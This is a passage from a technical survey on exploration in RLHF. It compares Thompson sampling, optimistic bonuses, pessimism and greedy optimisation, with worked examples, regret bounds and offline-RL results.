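*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of clipping by using coin flips as rewards. The average advantage is then zero, and a standard approximation that ignores clipping predicts no change in the variety of the policy's outputs, but with clipping the outputs became less varied. The paper also derives a limit on how much clipping can contribute to the gradient, and concludes that it provides no meaningful learning signal. Clipped training on fresh draws may therefore sharpen the policy, but nothing suggests that it would favour better responses.

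GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the true rewards in a group have variance v and the noise has variance τ², this standard deviation is about √(v + τ²), as *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out. Larger noise therefore shrinks the true reward differences in the advantages but leaves the KL penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as multiplying β by √(1 + τ²/v). If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the true rewards, the effective β more than doubles, and the policy stays closer to the reference policy on that prompt. This is a mild form of over-conservatism, though it restrains all responses to the prompt, not just the uncertain ones.

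The same paper tested removing this division when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a standard Bradley–Terry reward model. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, rose from 57 to 61 per cent. Removing the division made little difference on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related result, that gradient noise is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards, so prompts whose responses all score about the same produce the least reliable updates.

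*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) studies rewards of 0 or 1 that sometimes flip, and proves that training still improves on the reference policy but settles at a lower accuracy than it would without flips. By its formula, if 90 per cent of answers are correct and 10 per cent of rewards flip in each direction, a correct answer's lead over a wrong one falls from 3.3 to 2.1 standard deviations. About half of this fall occurs because flips reduce the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Draws from a posterior do not reduce this difference, because they average to μ.

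Individual runs can also end far from the average, even when the gradient is unbiased. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with rewards assigned at random. In one set of 16 runs of 500 updates each, accuracy started at 13.5 per cent and rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points, but one run finished at 80 per cent. Those rewards were pure noise, whereas in RLHF the mean reward and the KL penalty keep pulling the policy back towards the greedy solution, so fresh draws should cause less drift.

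### One draw held until training converges

The alternative is to draw one reward function and keep it until the policy has converged. Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026) call this KL-regularised Thompson sampling in *POETS*. Their method draws r̃ from the posterior, then uses the policy proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r̃(y)/β). As β approaches zero, this policy concentrates on the response with the highest drawn reward, which is ordinary Thompson sampling. The algorithm in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) likewise draws one function, computes the best policy for it, and draws again only when the next round of data collection begins.

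A single training run of this kind produces a policy for one random reward function, which may give some doubtful response an unusually high reward. Reproducing the average behaviour of Thompson sampling requires several policies, one per draw, and a random choice among them for each response. Training many separate language models would take a great deal of compute, so Menet and colleagues let 16 policies share almost all of their parameters. Each policy has a small set of additional parameters and its own random weights for the training examples, which stay the same whenever training reuses an example. The 16 policies took 7.7 per cent more time and 16.8 per cent more memory than one. The method needs no separate reward model, because every policy implies the reward function for which it would be optimal, which is β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant.

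Averaged over draws, the probability of a response y is

π_TS(y) = E[π_ref(y) · exp(r̃(y)/β) / Z(r̃)],

where Z(r̃) makes the probabilities for each draw sum to one. Fresh draws in effect average the rewards before the exponential, while held draws average the probabilities after it. The exponential rises ever more steeply, so a high draw can add much more to a response's probability than an equally low draw removes.

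The optimistic formula has the same exponential average, but it averages the numerator and denominator separately. This makes little difference for a response that is rare under the reference policy, because its drawn reward barely changes Z unless the draw is extreme, so held draws act much like optimism. For a common response, a high draw also raises Z, and the response's share can never exceed 100 per cent, so held draws raise that share much less than optimism does.

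O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, find a similar link in bandits. They study K-learning, which applies the optimistic formula to each action, and prove that, like Thompson sampling, it eventually tries every action that might be the best. In their example, one action has a reward of 1, another has a reward of either 2 or −2 with equal probability, and many others have rewards slightly below 1. Trying the unknown action once reveals its reward. The average regret is 2 for Thompson sampling and at most 2.2 for K-learning, compared with 1.5 for the best possible strategy. A policy that puts only the mean rewards into the exponential rarely tries the unknown action, and its regret grows with the number of other actions.

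### An example with two responses

Let β be 0.5. Response A's reward is known to be 1. Response B's reward has a normal posterior with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1, so B is probably slightly worse but may be much better. For any reward r_B assigned to B, the trained policy's odds of producing B rather than A are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp((r_B − 1)/0.5).

Greedy optimisation uses r_B = 0.8, which multiplies the odds by exp(−0.4), or 0.67. Since σ²/2β is 1, the pessimistic reward is −0.2 and the optimistic reward is 1.8, and these multiply the odds by 0.09 and 4.95. For held draws, the share has to be computed for every possible r_B and then averaged over the posterior, which requires numerical integration. The resulting shares for B are:

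| B's share under the reference policy | Pessimism | Greedy | Thompson sampling (held draws, averaged) | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 40% | 44% | 83% |
| 1% | 0.09% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 4.8% |

When the reference policy gives equal shares, Thompson sampling is on average close to greedy optimisation, because high and low draws nearly cancel. The individual policies, however, vary widely. A draw one standard deviation below the mean gives B a share of 8 per cent, and a draw one standard deviation above gives it 83 per cent, the same shares as under pessimism and optimism respectively. Nearly a third of draws are further from the mean than that.

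When B starts at 1 per cent, half of all draws still give it less than the greedy share of 0.7 per cent. But a low draw reduces B's share by less than one percentage point, while a high draw can add dozens. About 5 per cent of draws put B's reward above 2.4, and these account for half of its average share. In roughly one draw in 160, B's share exceeds 50 per cent. B's average share under Thompson sampling is therefore almost five times the greedy share and two-thirds of the optimistic one. If B starts at 0.01 per cent, Thompson sampling and optimism give it almost the same share, at 0.049 and 0.050 per cent.

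The order changes if the uncertain response is the common one. If B starts at 99 per cent, greedy optimisation gives it 98.5 per cent, Thompson sampling 94 per cent and pessimism 90 per cent. Held draws now lower B's probability, because in some of them A scores far higher than B.

Language models usually spread their probability over a vast number of responses, each rare, so the 1 per cent row is closer to ordinary RLHF. But errors often affect many responses at once. If a reward model overrates all dialogues between imaginary taxpayers by a similar amount, the relevant probability is the reference policy's chance of writing any such dialogue. In the 1 per cent row, replacing an optimistic bonus with held draws lowers B's share by a third, from 4.8 to 3.2 per cent. Replacing a pessimistic penalty with held draws raises B's share about 35-fold.

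Held draws have one clear advantage over both formulas, which is that their result does not depend on where the zero point of the reward is set. Preference data determine only the differences between rewards, so the variance of a single response's reward depends on the zero point chosen. The example treats A's reward as certain and assigns all the uncertainty to B. The same comparisons would fit equally well if each reward had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the two were perfectly negatively correlated. The pessimistic formula would then lower both rewards equally, and B's share in the first row would rise from 8 per cent to the greedy 40 per cent. The optimistic formula would also give 40 per cent. Thompson sampling would still give 44 per cent, because it depends only on the distribution of the difference between the rewards.

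### How much a drawn reward overstates the true one

For a held draw, the average gap between the drawn reward and the true reward of the policy's responses is

E[Σ π(y) · (r̃(y) − μ(y))],

where the sum is over responses and π is the best policy for r̃. The mean μ stands in for the true reward because, if the posterior is calibrated, the true reward equals μ on average, and a random draw reveals nothing more about it.

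For a normal variable, the average of (r̃ − μ) · f(r̃) equals σ² times the average slope of f, a result called Stein's lemma. Here f is the probability π(y). Raising r̃(y) slightly increases π(y) at a rate of π(y) · (1 − π(y))/β. If the errors for different responses are independent, the gap is therefore

Σ (σ(y)²/β) · E[π(y) · (1 − π(y))].

In the example only B's reward is uncertain, and σ²/β is 2. When B starts at 50 per cent, π(1 − π) averages about 0.15, so the drawn reward exceeds the true reward by 0.30. When B starts at 1 per cent, the gap is 0.05. For an optimistic policy the gaps are 0.83 and 0.05 respectively, because the reward used to train it is 1 too high whenever it produces B. A weaker KL penalty widens the gap for held draws. With equal starting shares, that gap is 0.05 at β = 5 and approaches 0.39 as β goes to zero.

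Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the chosen option tends to be one whose value was overestimated. In the paper's illustration, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is the expected disappointment. The gap formula gives the same number for three equally good, equally uncertain responses as β approaches zero. Smith and Winkler's correction to the paper (2007) confirms that disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. In the formula, π(1 − π) also shrinks once one response is clearly ahead.

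*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) covers the case where the options' true values differ. If true differences account for a share h² of the variance in measured values, the best-measured option's measured value exceeds its true value by (1 − h²) times the gap that would occur if all the differences were noise. With h² = 0.5, the 0.85 in the illustration would fall to about 0.42.

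Smith and Winkler propose replacing raw estimates with posterior means, which pull extreme estimates back towards what was plausible before seeing the data. This removes the gap for a greedy policy, because the policy depends only on the data and, given the data, a calibrated posterior mean is right on average for every response, including those the policy favours. The posterior mean can still be wrong about a particular response, but it does not systematically overrate responses.

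An ordinary reward model does not have this property, because maximum likelihood produces a best fit and not a posterior mean. If its score is the true reward plus independent normal noise, Stein's lemma applies to the noise just as it does to a random draw, and the gap has the same formula. Holding one draw from the posterior thus brings back the kind of error that averaging over the posterior removes. On fixed data, a held draw offers no more protection against overoptimisation than the posterior mean does.

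The calculation covers only errors that are normal, independent and correctly represented in the posterior. On unfamiliar responses, a reward model can make errors that its posterior doesn't account for. The greedy gap is then no longer zero, and held draws contain the same errors.

The 0.30 gap can also be read as regret from exploration. Menet and colleagues measure soft regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward, counting the KL penalty for both. As in Osband and Van Roy's comparison, the best achievable values for the true and the drawn reward function are equal on average if the posterior is calibrated. The KL penalties then cancel, so the average soft regret of one round equals the gap. A greedy policy has lower expected soft regret in any single round because it maximises the expected objective, but it can get stuck on A.

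Menet and colleagues prove that, with a Gaussian prior and an observed reward after every round, total soft regret over T rounds grows at most like √(T · γ_T), where γ_T is the most information T observations can give about the reward function. When γ_T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round approaches zero, because each observation reduces σ. Without new observations σ stays the same, and each new draw in the first row of the example loses another 0.30 on average.

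## Proofs for RLHF with continuing feedback: bonuses, random draws and greedy optimisation

In online RLHF, labellers compare responses and never give a numerical reward. Theorists have proved regret bounds for learning from these comparisons using methods that draw rewards at random, methods that add exploratory bonuses, and greedy optimisation. Greedy optimisation learns quickly without bonuses or random draws when the KL penalty is strong compared with the range of rewards, but with a weak penalty it can take exponentially long to find a good response that the reference policy rarely gives.

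### Algorithms that draw rewards at random

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, treat a response as a path of H steps, which in a language model would be tokens. In each round the learner produces two paths and may ask a labeller which is better. Their first algorithm is for linear models, where the reward of a step and the probabilities of the next state both depend linearly on d known features. Each round has five steps:

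1. Fit the reward weights to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Add normal noise to the weights, with more noise in directions that the comparisons have tested less.
3. Work backwards from the last step to estimate the value of each action, and add noise to these estimates too.
4. Produce one path with the policy that is best under the noisy estimates, and the other with the previous round's policy.
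5. Draw pairs of reward functions from the noisy distribution, and ask for a label only if they disagree about the two paths by more than a threshold ε on average.

The noise makes the problem computationally tractable. Labellers compare whole paths, so the uncertainty about a path is not simply the sum of the uncertainties about its steps, and an optimistic learner has to search over entire policies. Earlier algorithms of this kind were intractable even with a small, finite set of states. Randomly drawn weights give each step its own reward, so standard dynamic programming can find the best policy for those rewards. Wu and Sun describe their algorithm as the first for preference feedback to combine polynomial running time with worst-case regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T.

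Up to logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with T, the regret is at most of order

√T · d³ · H^(5/2) · γ + ε · T · √d,

and the number of labels is at most of order d⁴γ⁴/ε². Here γ = √(κ + B²), where B limits the size of the reward weights and κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the preference curve. With ε = 1/√T, regret grows like √T, but the learner may need a label in every round. With ε = T^(−1/4), the number of labels grows only like √T, and regret grows like T^(3/4). No algorithm can improve on this trade-off in T. The dependence on d is much worse than in a linear bandit, and the algorithm widens its draws by about γ√d, much like the inflated posteriors in the bandit proofs.

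Wu and Sun's second algorithm is Thompson sampling for non-linear models. It draws a reward function and a model of the environment from their posteriors, computes the best policy for that pair, and compares a path from this policy with one from the previous round's policy. Its regret, averaged over a correct prior, also grows like √T if ε is small enough. The bound includes a factor called the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest list of inputs in which each input's value can't be determined from the values of the earlier ones. Wu and Sun's examples of models with a small eluder dimension are linear functions and close relatives of them, and don't include large neural networks.

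The algorithm in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* needs no separate reward function. It draws a value function, which gives the total future reward of each action in each state, and again uses the previous round's policy for comparison. Its Bayesian regret is at most of order κH√(dT), up to a factor that depends on the size of the function class. Here d is now a version of the eluder dimension for value functions.

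The proof assumes that the class contains the true value function, and that looking one step further ahead never leads outside the class. Both conditions must still hold once the class also includes every average of functions that a posterior could produce. Averages of linear functions are linear, so they cause no difficulty. Adding averages to a finite class may cause difficulty, because T comparisons can have 2^T outcomes, each with its own posterior, and the logarithm of the class size can therefore grow in proportion to T. The regret bound then also grows in proportion to T, so it doesn't guarantee learning.

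The factor κ can also be very large. For the Bradley–Terry curve with path rewards between 0 and H, Wu and Sun give κ = exp(H) + 2 + exp(−H), or about 22,000 for H = 10. The value-function paper wrongly gives κ = 2 for the same curve. The curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so κ must be at least 4.

These regret bounds don't measure how much any single trained policy is overoptimised. A total regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds could come from losing 1 in each of 100 rounds and nothing in the rest. The algorithms also optimise each drawn function completely, with no KL penalty to limit how far that round's policy shifts towards responses the function scores too highly. As in the bandit proofs, only later labels correct such mistakes.

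### Exploratory bonuses and the free constant

The online method of Cen and colleagues favours reward functions with a high J(r), the best value that the RLHF objective could reach if r were the true reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every response raises J(r) by that constant but leaves the fit to the comparisons unchanged. The method can therefore increase J(r) without limit unless something fixes the constant.

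Cen and colleagues fix it by requiring the average reward to be zero under a chosen calibration policy π_cal. This also makes the bonus easy to compute. By the exact solution to the RLHF objective, r(x, y) equals β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x), and J(r) is the average of β · log Z(x) over prompts. Averaging both sides over the calibration policy's responses removes r, which leaves

J(r) = −β · E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π_cal.

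The bonus therefore rewards a policy for making the calibration responses less likely, without requiring an estimate of uncertainty. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same term in its method, XPO. One response in each pair comes from the reference policy, and training lowers the probability of such responses. Both methods build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons using the reward function that the policy implies instead of a separate reward model.

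Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that this family of bonuses does not produce optimism. For the usual KL penalty, also called reverse KL, they start from

J(r) = β · log E[exp(r(x, y)/β)], with y drawn from π_ref,

for a single prompt. They then replace r with the reward that the policy implies, β · log(π/π_ref). The average becomes E[π/π_ref], which is always 1, so its logarithm is 0. The bonus disappears, and training with it leads to the same policies as training without it.

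This calculation is correct, but it does not cover the normalised bonuses of Cen and colleagues or Xie and colleagues. The implied reward in the proof has no added constant, and only this choice makes J(r) zero for every policy. If rewards instead average zero under the reference policy, that policy has a value of zero, because it incurs no penalty. J(r) is the value of the best policy, so it is positive whenever any policy does better than the reference policy. The bonus is therefore zero only for a policy that equals π_ref, and it pushes the trained policy away from π_ref.

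The bonus mainly pushes the estimated reward of a rare response upwards. Suppose β = 0.5 and the reference policy gives response A 99 per cent of the time and response B 1 per cent. The normalised bonus is 0.021 for a reward function that rates B higher than A by 1, but only 0.006 for one that rates B lower by 1. When few comparisons involve B, the method will therefore lean towards the reward function that favours B. Without the normalisation, both functions could have a J of zero, in which case the bonus would not distinguish them.

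Li and colleagues also prove that the same bonus pulls the policy towards the reference policy π_ref under other penalties for departing from it, such as the Hellinger distance and forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the KL formula. With forward KL, for instance, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's responses, which is highest when the policies are equal. This result also depends on leaving out the constant. If rewards are centred on the reference policy, that policy again has a value of zero, whatever the penalty, and the bonus favours moving away from it.

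Their most general theorem is overstated even without the constant. Its proof shows only that the bonus is stationary at π_ref, which could be a maximum or a minimum. For the Pearson χ² divergence, which they list as covered, the bonus is the average squared ratio π/π_ref minus 1. This is smallest at π_ref, so the bonus pushes the policy away from π_ref.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bonuses work in practice, which they attribute to approximations and adaptations. They object that Cen and colleagues replace samples from π_cal with rejected responses, over which rewards need not average zero. Rewards can be shifted to average zero over any fixed distribution, so this alone is not a problem. But the theory requires π_cal to be independent of the algorithm, and in online training the rejected responses depend on it.

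### A corrected bonus and its results

The corrected bonus of Li and colleagues uses a function that decreases as the policy's probability of a response rises. In its simplest form with reverse KL, the bonus is the average of −π(y|x) over the reference policy's responses. Other versions use 1/π(y|x) or an inverse hyperbolic tangent. All three satisfy what Li and colleagues adopt as their definition of optimism, which is that the bonus should raise a response's probability more the rarer the response has been in past samples. In practice, they use the reference policy to estimate this rarity. Rarity is a crude proxy for epistemic uncertainty, because nonsense is also rare, and a reward model may score it as bad with little uncertainty.

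The experiments tested the bonus in three rounds of online training with two language models of about 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a reward model labelled the pairs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained policy won against the model it started from, with the usual KL penalty. SELM is an earlier bonus method that subtracts the average reward of the reference policy's responses.

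| Starting model | DPO, no bonus | SELM | XPO | Cen and colleagues' bonus | Corrected bonus, three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | 78.4 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 78.6 | 79.7–81.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 73.1 | 74.2 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 74.3–75.0 |

The corrected bonus beat DPO by one to three percentage points, while the older bonuses sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. On AlpacaEval 2, a separate instruction-following test, DPO scored 25.7 per cent and the three corrected versions scored 28.3, 26.1 and 24.9. Li and colleagues also tried the uncorrected bonus, which omits the constant, with the Hellinger and forward KL penalties. It scored below DPO in three of four comparisons, by up to 3.6 points, which fits their theorem.

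The gains were larger on difficult mathematics. The researchers removed about 5,000 problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000. Across three mathematics tests, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 56.9 per cent with DPO to between 61.9 and 62.8 per cent with the bonus. On the AIME 2025 competition, it rose from 23 to between 28 and 29 per cent. These problems suit exploration well because correct answers were rare by design and an automatic checker judged the answers. The checker took the place of a learned reward model, so there were no reward errors to exploit.

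### Large reward differences are hard to learn from comparisons

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, also argue that exploratory bonuses lead to overestimated rewards for uncertain responses, which does harm if developers release the policy before new labels correct the estimates.

Their other criticism is that all earlier guarantees for online RLHF require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, R_max. The number grows this fast because the Bradley–Terry curve is flat at its ends. Suppose the learner compares each of two responses with the same poor response, and their rewards are higher than its reward by 5 and 6. They win 99.3 and 99.8 per cent of the time, and telling these rates apart by two standard errors takes about 2,000 comparisons for each response. If the learner instead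 compares them with a rival as good as the weaker of the two, they win 50 and 73 per cent of the time, and about 33 comparisons each are enough.

The reference policy therefore provides poor opponents once the trained policy has improved. Chen and colleagues train in stages, taking the second response of each pair from the previous stage's policy. They also base the bonus on the predicted chance of beating that opponent, which cannot exceed 1, instead of on the predicted reward. The proof relies on an inequality that converts win rates into rewards. If a response's reward exceeds its opponent's by at most 1, the gap between its reward and the best response's is at most 20 · R_max times the gap between their win rates against that opponent. The required number of comparisons then grows only polynomially with R_max.

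Chen and colleagues find the same exponential growth in the bounds for methods that use no bonus and explore only through the policy's own randomness. The bounds for random draws contain a corresponding factor, κ, which also grows exponentially with the range of path rewards. Replacing a bonus with Thompson sampling would not remove this growth, but choosing better opponents might help either method. Wu and Sun compare each path with one from the previous round's policy, but their analysis still uses the smallest slope of the curve.

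### Why greedy optimisation can be enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse a learner that uses neither random rewards nor a bonus. In each round it samples one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and a labeller compares them. The learner refits the reward function to all the comparisons by maximum likelihood, then uses the exact KL-regularised policy for that fit. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total soft regret, which counts the KL penalty, is at most of order

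exp(1/β) · d · log(N · T),

where d is an eluder dimension and N is the number of candidate reward functions. The true reward function must be one of the N candidates.

The proof starts from the formula for the best policy. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and so does its average Z. For any candidate reward function, the best policy's probability of giving a response is therefore between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times the reference policy's. This means that any response some candidate policy gives often keeps a minimum probability of appearing in the data, whereas in an ordinary bandit the best policy may always choose an action that the starting policy almost never tries.

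The second part concerns the loss caused by a reward error. In an ordinary bandit, a tiny error can change which action looks best, and the learner can then lose the whole difference in reward between two actions. With a KL penalty, a small error shifts the probabilities only slightly. The learner stays near the maximum of a smooth objective, so the loss grows with the square of the error. Wu and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 1/β times the average squared reward error under a policy between the learned one and the best one. For two equally good responses with equal starting probabilities and β = 0.5, an error of 0.2 in their reward difference causes a loss of about 0.010, and an error of 0.1 causes a loss of about 0.0025.

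Because the ratios are bounded, this squared error can be related to errors on the responses that labellers have compared, and more data reduces those errors. If errors shrink like 1/√t after t rounds, their squares shrink like 1/t. Over 10,000 rounds, 1/√t adds up to about 200 and 1/t to about 10. Over T rounds, the first sum grows like √T and the second like log T.

In this regime, a held random draw loses about twice as much per round as greedy optimisation of the posterior mean, provided the posterior is calibrated and errors are small. The true reward and the drawn reward then vary independently around the posterior mean with the same variance, so the difference between them has twice the variance of the difference between the true reward and the mean. The held draw has to produce better data to make up for the larger loss.

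Earlier optimistic methods also achieve log T regret with a KL penalty, and without the extra factor of exp(1/β), but they need a lot of computation to estimate uncertainty. Wu and colleagues compared greedy and optimistic methods in a simulation with six actions, five-dimensional features and β = 1. Greedy optimisation and two sizes of bonus improved at nearly the same speed, although the greedy learner's total regret became slightly higher over time. The factor exp(1/β) is only 2.7 at β = 1, so the simulation did not test the small values of β at which greedy optimisation should perform poorly. Wu and colleagues also extend the log T result to preferences that no reward function can explain, such as cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

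They prove a similar theorem for fixed data. The greedy policy comes within ε of the best KL-regularised value, with high probability, if the number of comparisons is at least

(6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C · log(N/δ)/ε,

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio between the reference policy's probability of producing a pair of responses and the frequency of that pair in the data. Data that match the reference policy have C = 1. Good coverage of that one policy is enough because every candidate policy stays within a fixed factor of it. The learner needs no pessimism, and halving ε only doubles the number of comparisons.

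But the constants are very large when the penalty is weak. With rewards between 0 and 1, and before multiplying by C, log(N/δ) and 1/ε, the formula gives about 120 comparisons for β = 1, 1,800 for β = 0.5 and 79 billion for β = 0.1. If rewards span a wider range, β must be proportionally larger for the same guarantee, because the relevant quantity is the range divided by β. In both theorems, the KL penalty limits the effect of reward errors by keeping the policy near the reference policy, which can be over-conservative if the best responses are far from it.

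### Learning only which response is best

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that log T regret understates how fast greedy methods learn. Soft regret continues until all the policy's probabilities are right, including those of mediocre responses. Kang's alternative, temperature-zero regret, counts only the true reward lost by choosing the response the fitted reward function ranks highest. By this measure, the total regret of greedy online RLHF stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. With fixed data from the reference policy, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

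The result requires that, under every reward function in the class, the best response to each prompt beats every other response by at least some fixed margin. Given the other assumptions, any function that ranks a wrong response highest for too many prompts then predicts the labels measurably worse than the true function. The probability that such a function still fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

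Kang repeated the six-action simulation with β at 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Loss per round was almost zero well before round 100, while the learner was still sampling responses at random. With fixed data, an exponential curve fit the decline in loss over the first 1,000 comparisons better than a 1/n curve. The best action in the chosen problem always led by at least 0.27, but some functions in the fitted class had no such lead, so the simulation did not meet all of the theorem's conditions.

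The margin is hard to justify for language models, because changing one unimportant word in the best answer usually produces an answer that is almost as good. Temperature-zero regret also describes a different use of the reward function, in which the learner chooses the highest-scoring of all possible responses. This amounts to optimising the reward with no KL penalty, which is where overoptimisation is normally worst. Kang's theorem rules out overoptimisation by assuming that the class contains the true reward function and that the learner has enough data to identify the right response. The online limit does not grow with the number of rounds, but it contains a factor of exp(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after centring.

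### When greedy optimisation takes exponentially long

Xie and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion about greedy optimisation. They study online DPO, which fits the comparisons without a bonus and samples new pairs from the resulting policy. Kang shows that with exact optimisation this is the same as greedy RLHF. For any β below about 0.087, there is a problem with only two responses in which every policy that online DPO produces can remain at least 1/8 below the best KL-regularised value for

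½ · exp(1/(8β))

rounds. This happens with a probability that does not shrink as β falls. The formula gives about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

The two results are compatible because a bound of order exp(1/β) · log T guarantees almost nothing until T is very large, and the delay that Xie and colleagues describe happens before then. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their exponential factor is necessary. The example of Xie and colleagues suggests that greedy methods cannot avoid some exponential factor, though perhaps with a much smaller exponent. The two algorithms sample their pairs slightly differently, but taking one response from the reference policy would hardly help if that policy almost never gives the better response.

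A response that the reference policy rarely gives can still dominate the best policy. Suppose β = 0.05, a common response has a known reward of 0, and a rare response, which the reference policy gives about once in 22,000 samples, has a true reward of 1. The best policy multiplies the rare response's odds by exp(20), or about 485 million, and so gives it more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The KL-regularised value of that policy is about 0.5. A greedy learner that initially estimates both rewards at 0 keeps the reference policy, which has a value of 0, and needs about 22,000 samples on average to see the rare response.

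Thompson sampling can find the rare response much sooner. Suppose the response's reward has a normal posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The drawn reward exceeds 0.5 in 16 per cent of draws, and the policy for such a draw gives the rare response at least half of the time. The learner can therefore expect such a policy within about six rounds if it holds each draw until training converges. With β = 1, the same draw would make almost no difference, because a reward of 0.5 would multiply the odds by only 1.6. But even the best policy would then give the rare response only about once in 8,000 samples, so the learner would lose very little by missing it.

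Language models can produce many rare responses, and most are bad. Suppose there were 1,000 equally rare kinds of response, only one of them good, with independent posteriors like the one above. Thompson sampling would tend to try whichever kind had the highest draw. If one comparison were enough to rule out each bad kind, finding the good one would take about 500 rounds on average. That is far fewer than 22,000, but the labellers would still see hundreds of bad responses.

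An exploratory bonus can also overcome the delay. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO finds a near-optimal policy without an exponential dependence on 1/β, even if the reference policy rarely gives good responses. They note that Cen and colleagues' guarantee for linear rewards does depend exponentially on the KL coefficient. For random draws, the proofs by Wu and Sun and in the value-function paper use comparisons but no KL penalty. The proof by Menet and colleagues includes the penalty but assumes that the learner observes numerical rewards.

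## Fixed data: posterior sampling in place of pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

When labellers keep comparing responses, a bad draw affects one round of learning and the new comparisons improve the data, but when the preference data are fixed, a single draw can decide the final policy. Researchers have studied decisions from fixed data mostly in offline reinforcement learning, where a learner must produce a policy from a record of past actions and their results, without trying anything itself. Pessimism is the standard approach there, but a few methods draw from a posterior instead.

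### Why pessimism became standard

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use a bandit to illustrate the problem. Action a has a true average reward of μ(a), and the dataset contains N(a) tries of it, each with noise of standard deviation 1. The average reward over those tries, μ̂(a), is typically off by about 1/√N(a). A greedy learner picks the action with the highest μ̂(a), which is often one that was tried only a few times and got lucky. This is the optimizer's curse again, and unequal amounts of data make it worse.

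Suppose the record has 100 tries of an action worth 0.5 and one try of each of 100 actions worth 0. The best of the 100 single tries averages about 2.5, so the greedy learner almost always picks a worthless action. A pessimistic learner that subtracts 3/√N(a) from each action's average scores the well-tried action at about 0.2. A worthless action needs a result of about 3.2 to beat that, and in 93 per cent of such records no worthless action gets one.

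The general argument is short. Suppose the penalty Γ(a) is at least as large as the error in μ̂(a) for every action, and let â be the action with the highest penalised score. Then for any other action a*,

μ(â) ≥ μ̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ μ̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The loss against a* is at most 2Γ(a*), no matter how little the record contains about anything else. The same steps bound a greedy learner's loss by Γ(a*) + Γ(â), where Γ(â) may be very large.

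Jin and colleagues extend this to problems with H steps by working backwards from the last step and subtracting a penalty from each value estimate. For linear models with d features, the penalty is a multiple of √(xᵀV⁻¹x), the same uncertainty an optimistic learner adds. With K recorded paths, the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most order d^(3/2) · H²/√K, up to logarithmic factors, provided the data cover the best policy well. Earlier proofs typically required the data to cover every policy, which real datasets seldom do.

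### Optimism and greedy choice have the same worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare learners that pick the action with the largest

μ̂(a) + α/√N(a).

A positive α gives optimism, zero gives greedy choice and a negative α gives pessimism. With k actions and average rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected loss is at most

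12 · √(log(k/δ)/N_min)

for every α between −√(2 log(k/δ)) and √(2 log(k/δ)). Here N_min is the number of tries of the least-tried action, and δ is a small number that depends only on k and N_min. No method can improve on this worst case by more than a logarithmic factor, so all three rules are nearly minimax optimal.

Thompson sampling has nearly the same guarantee, because the theorem also allows a different α for each action. With a flat prior, the draw for an action is μ̂(a) + Z/√N(a), where Z is standard normal. All the Z values fall within the permitted range with probability at least 1 − δ, and the remaining cases add at most δ to the expected loss. This raises the bound by less than half.

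The rules tie in the worst case because in some problems the best action is also the least tried, and no rule can find it reliably. On individual problems they differ a great deal. Pessimism does well if the data include many tries of at least one good action, while optimism needs many tries of all the bad ones so that the learner can rule them out. In simulations with 100 actions, Xiao and colleagues found cases where each of the three rules was the best. They also prove that any method that is optimal on some problem does arbitrarily worse than the best method on another.

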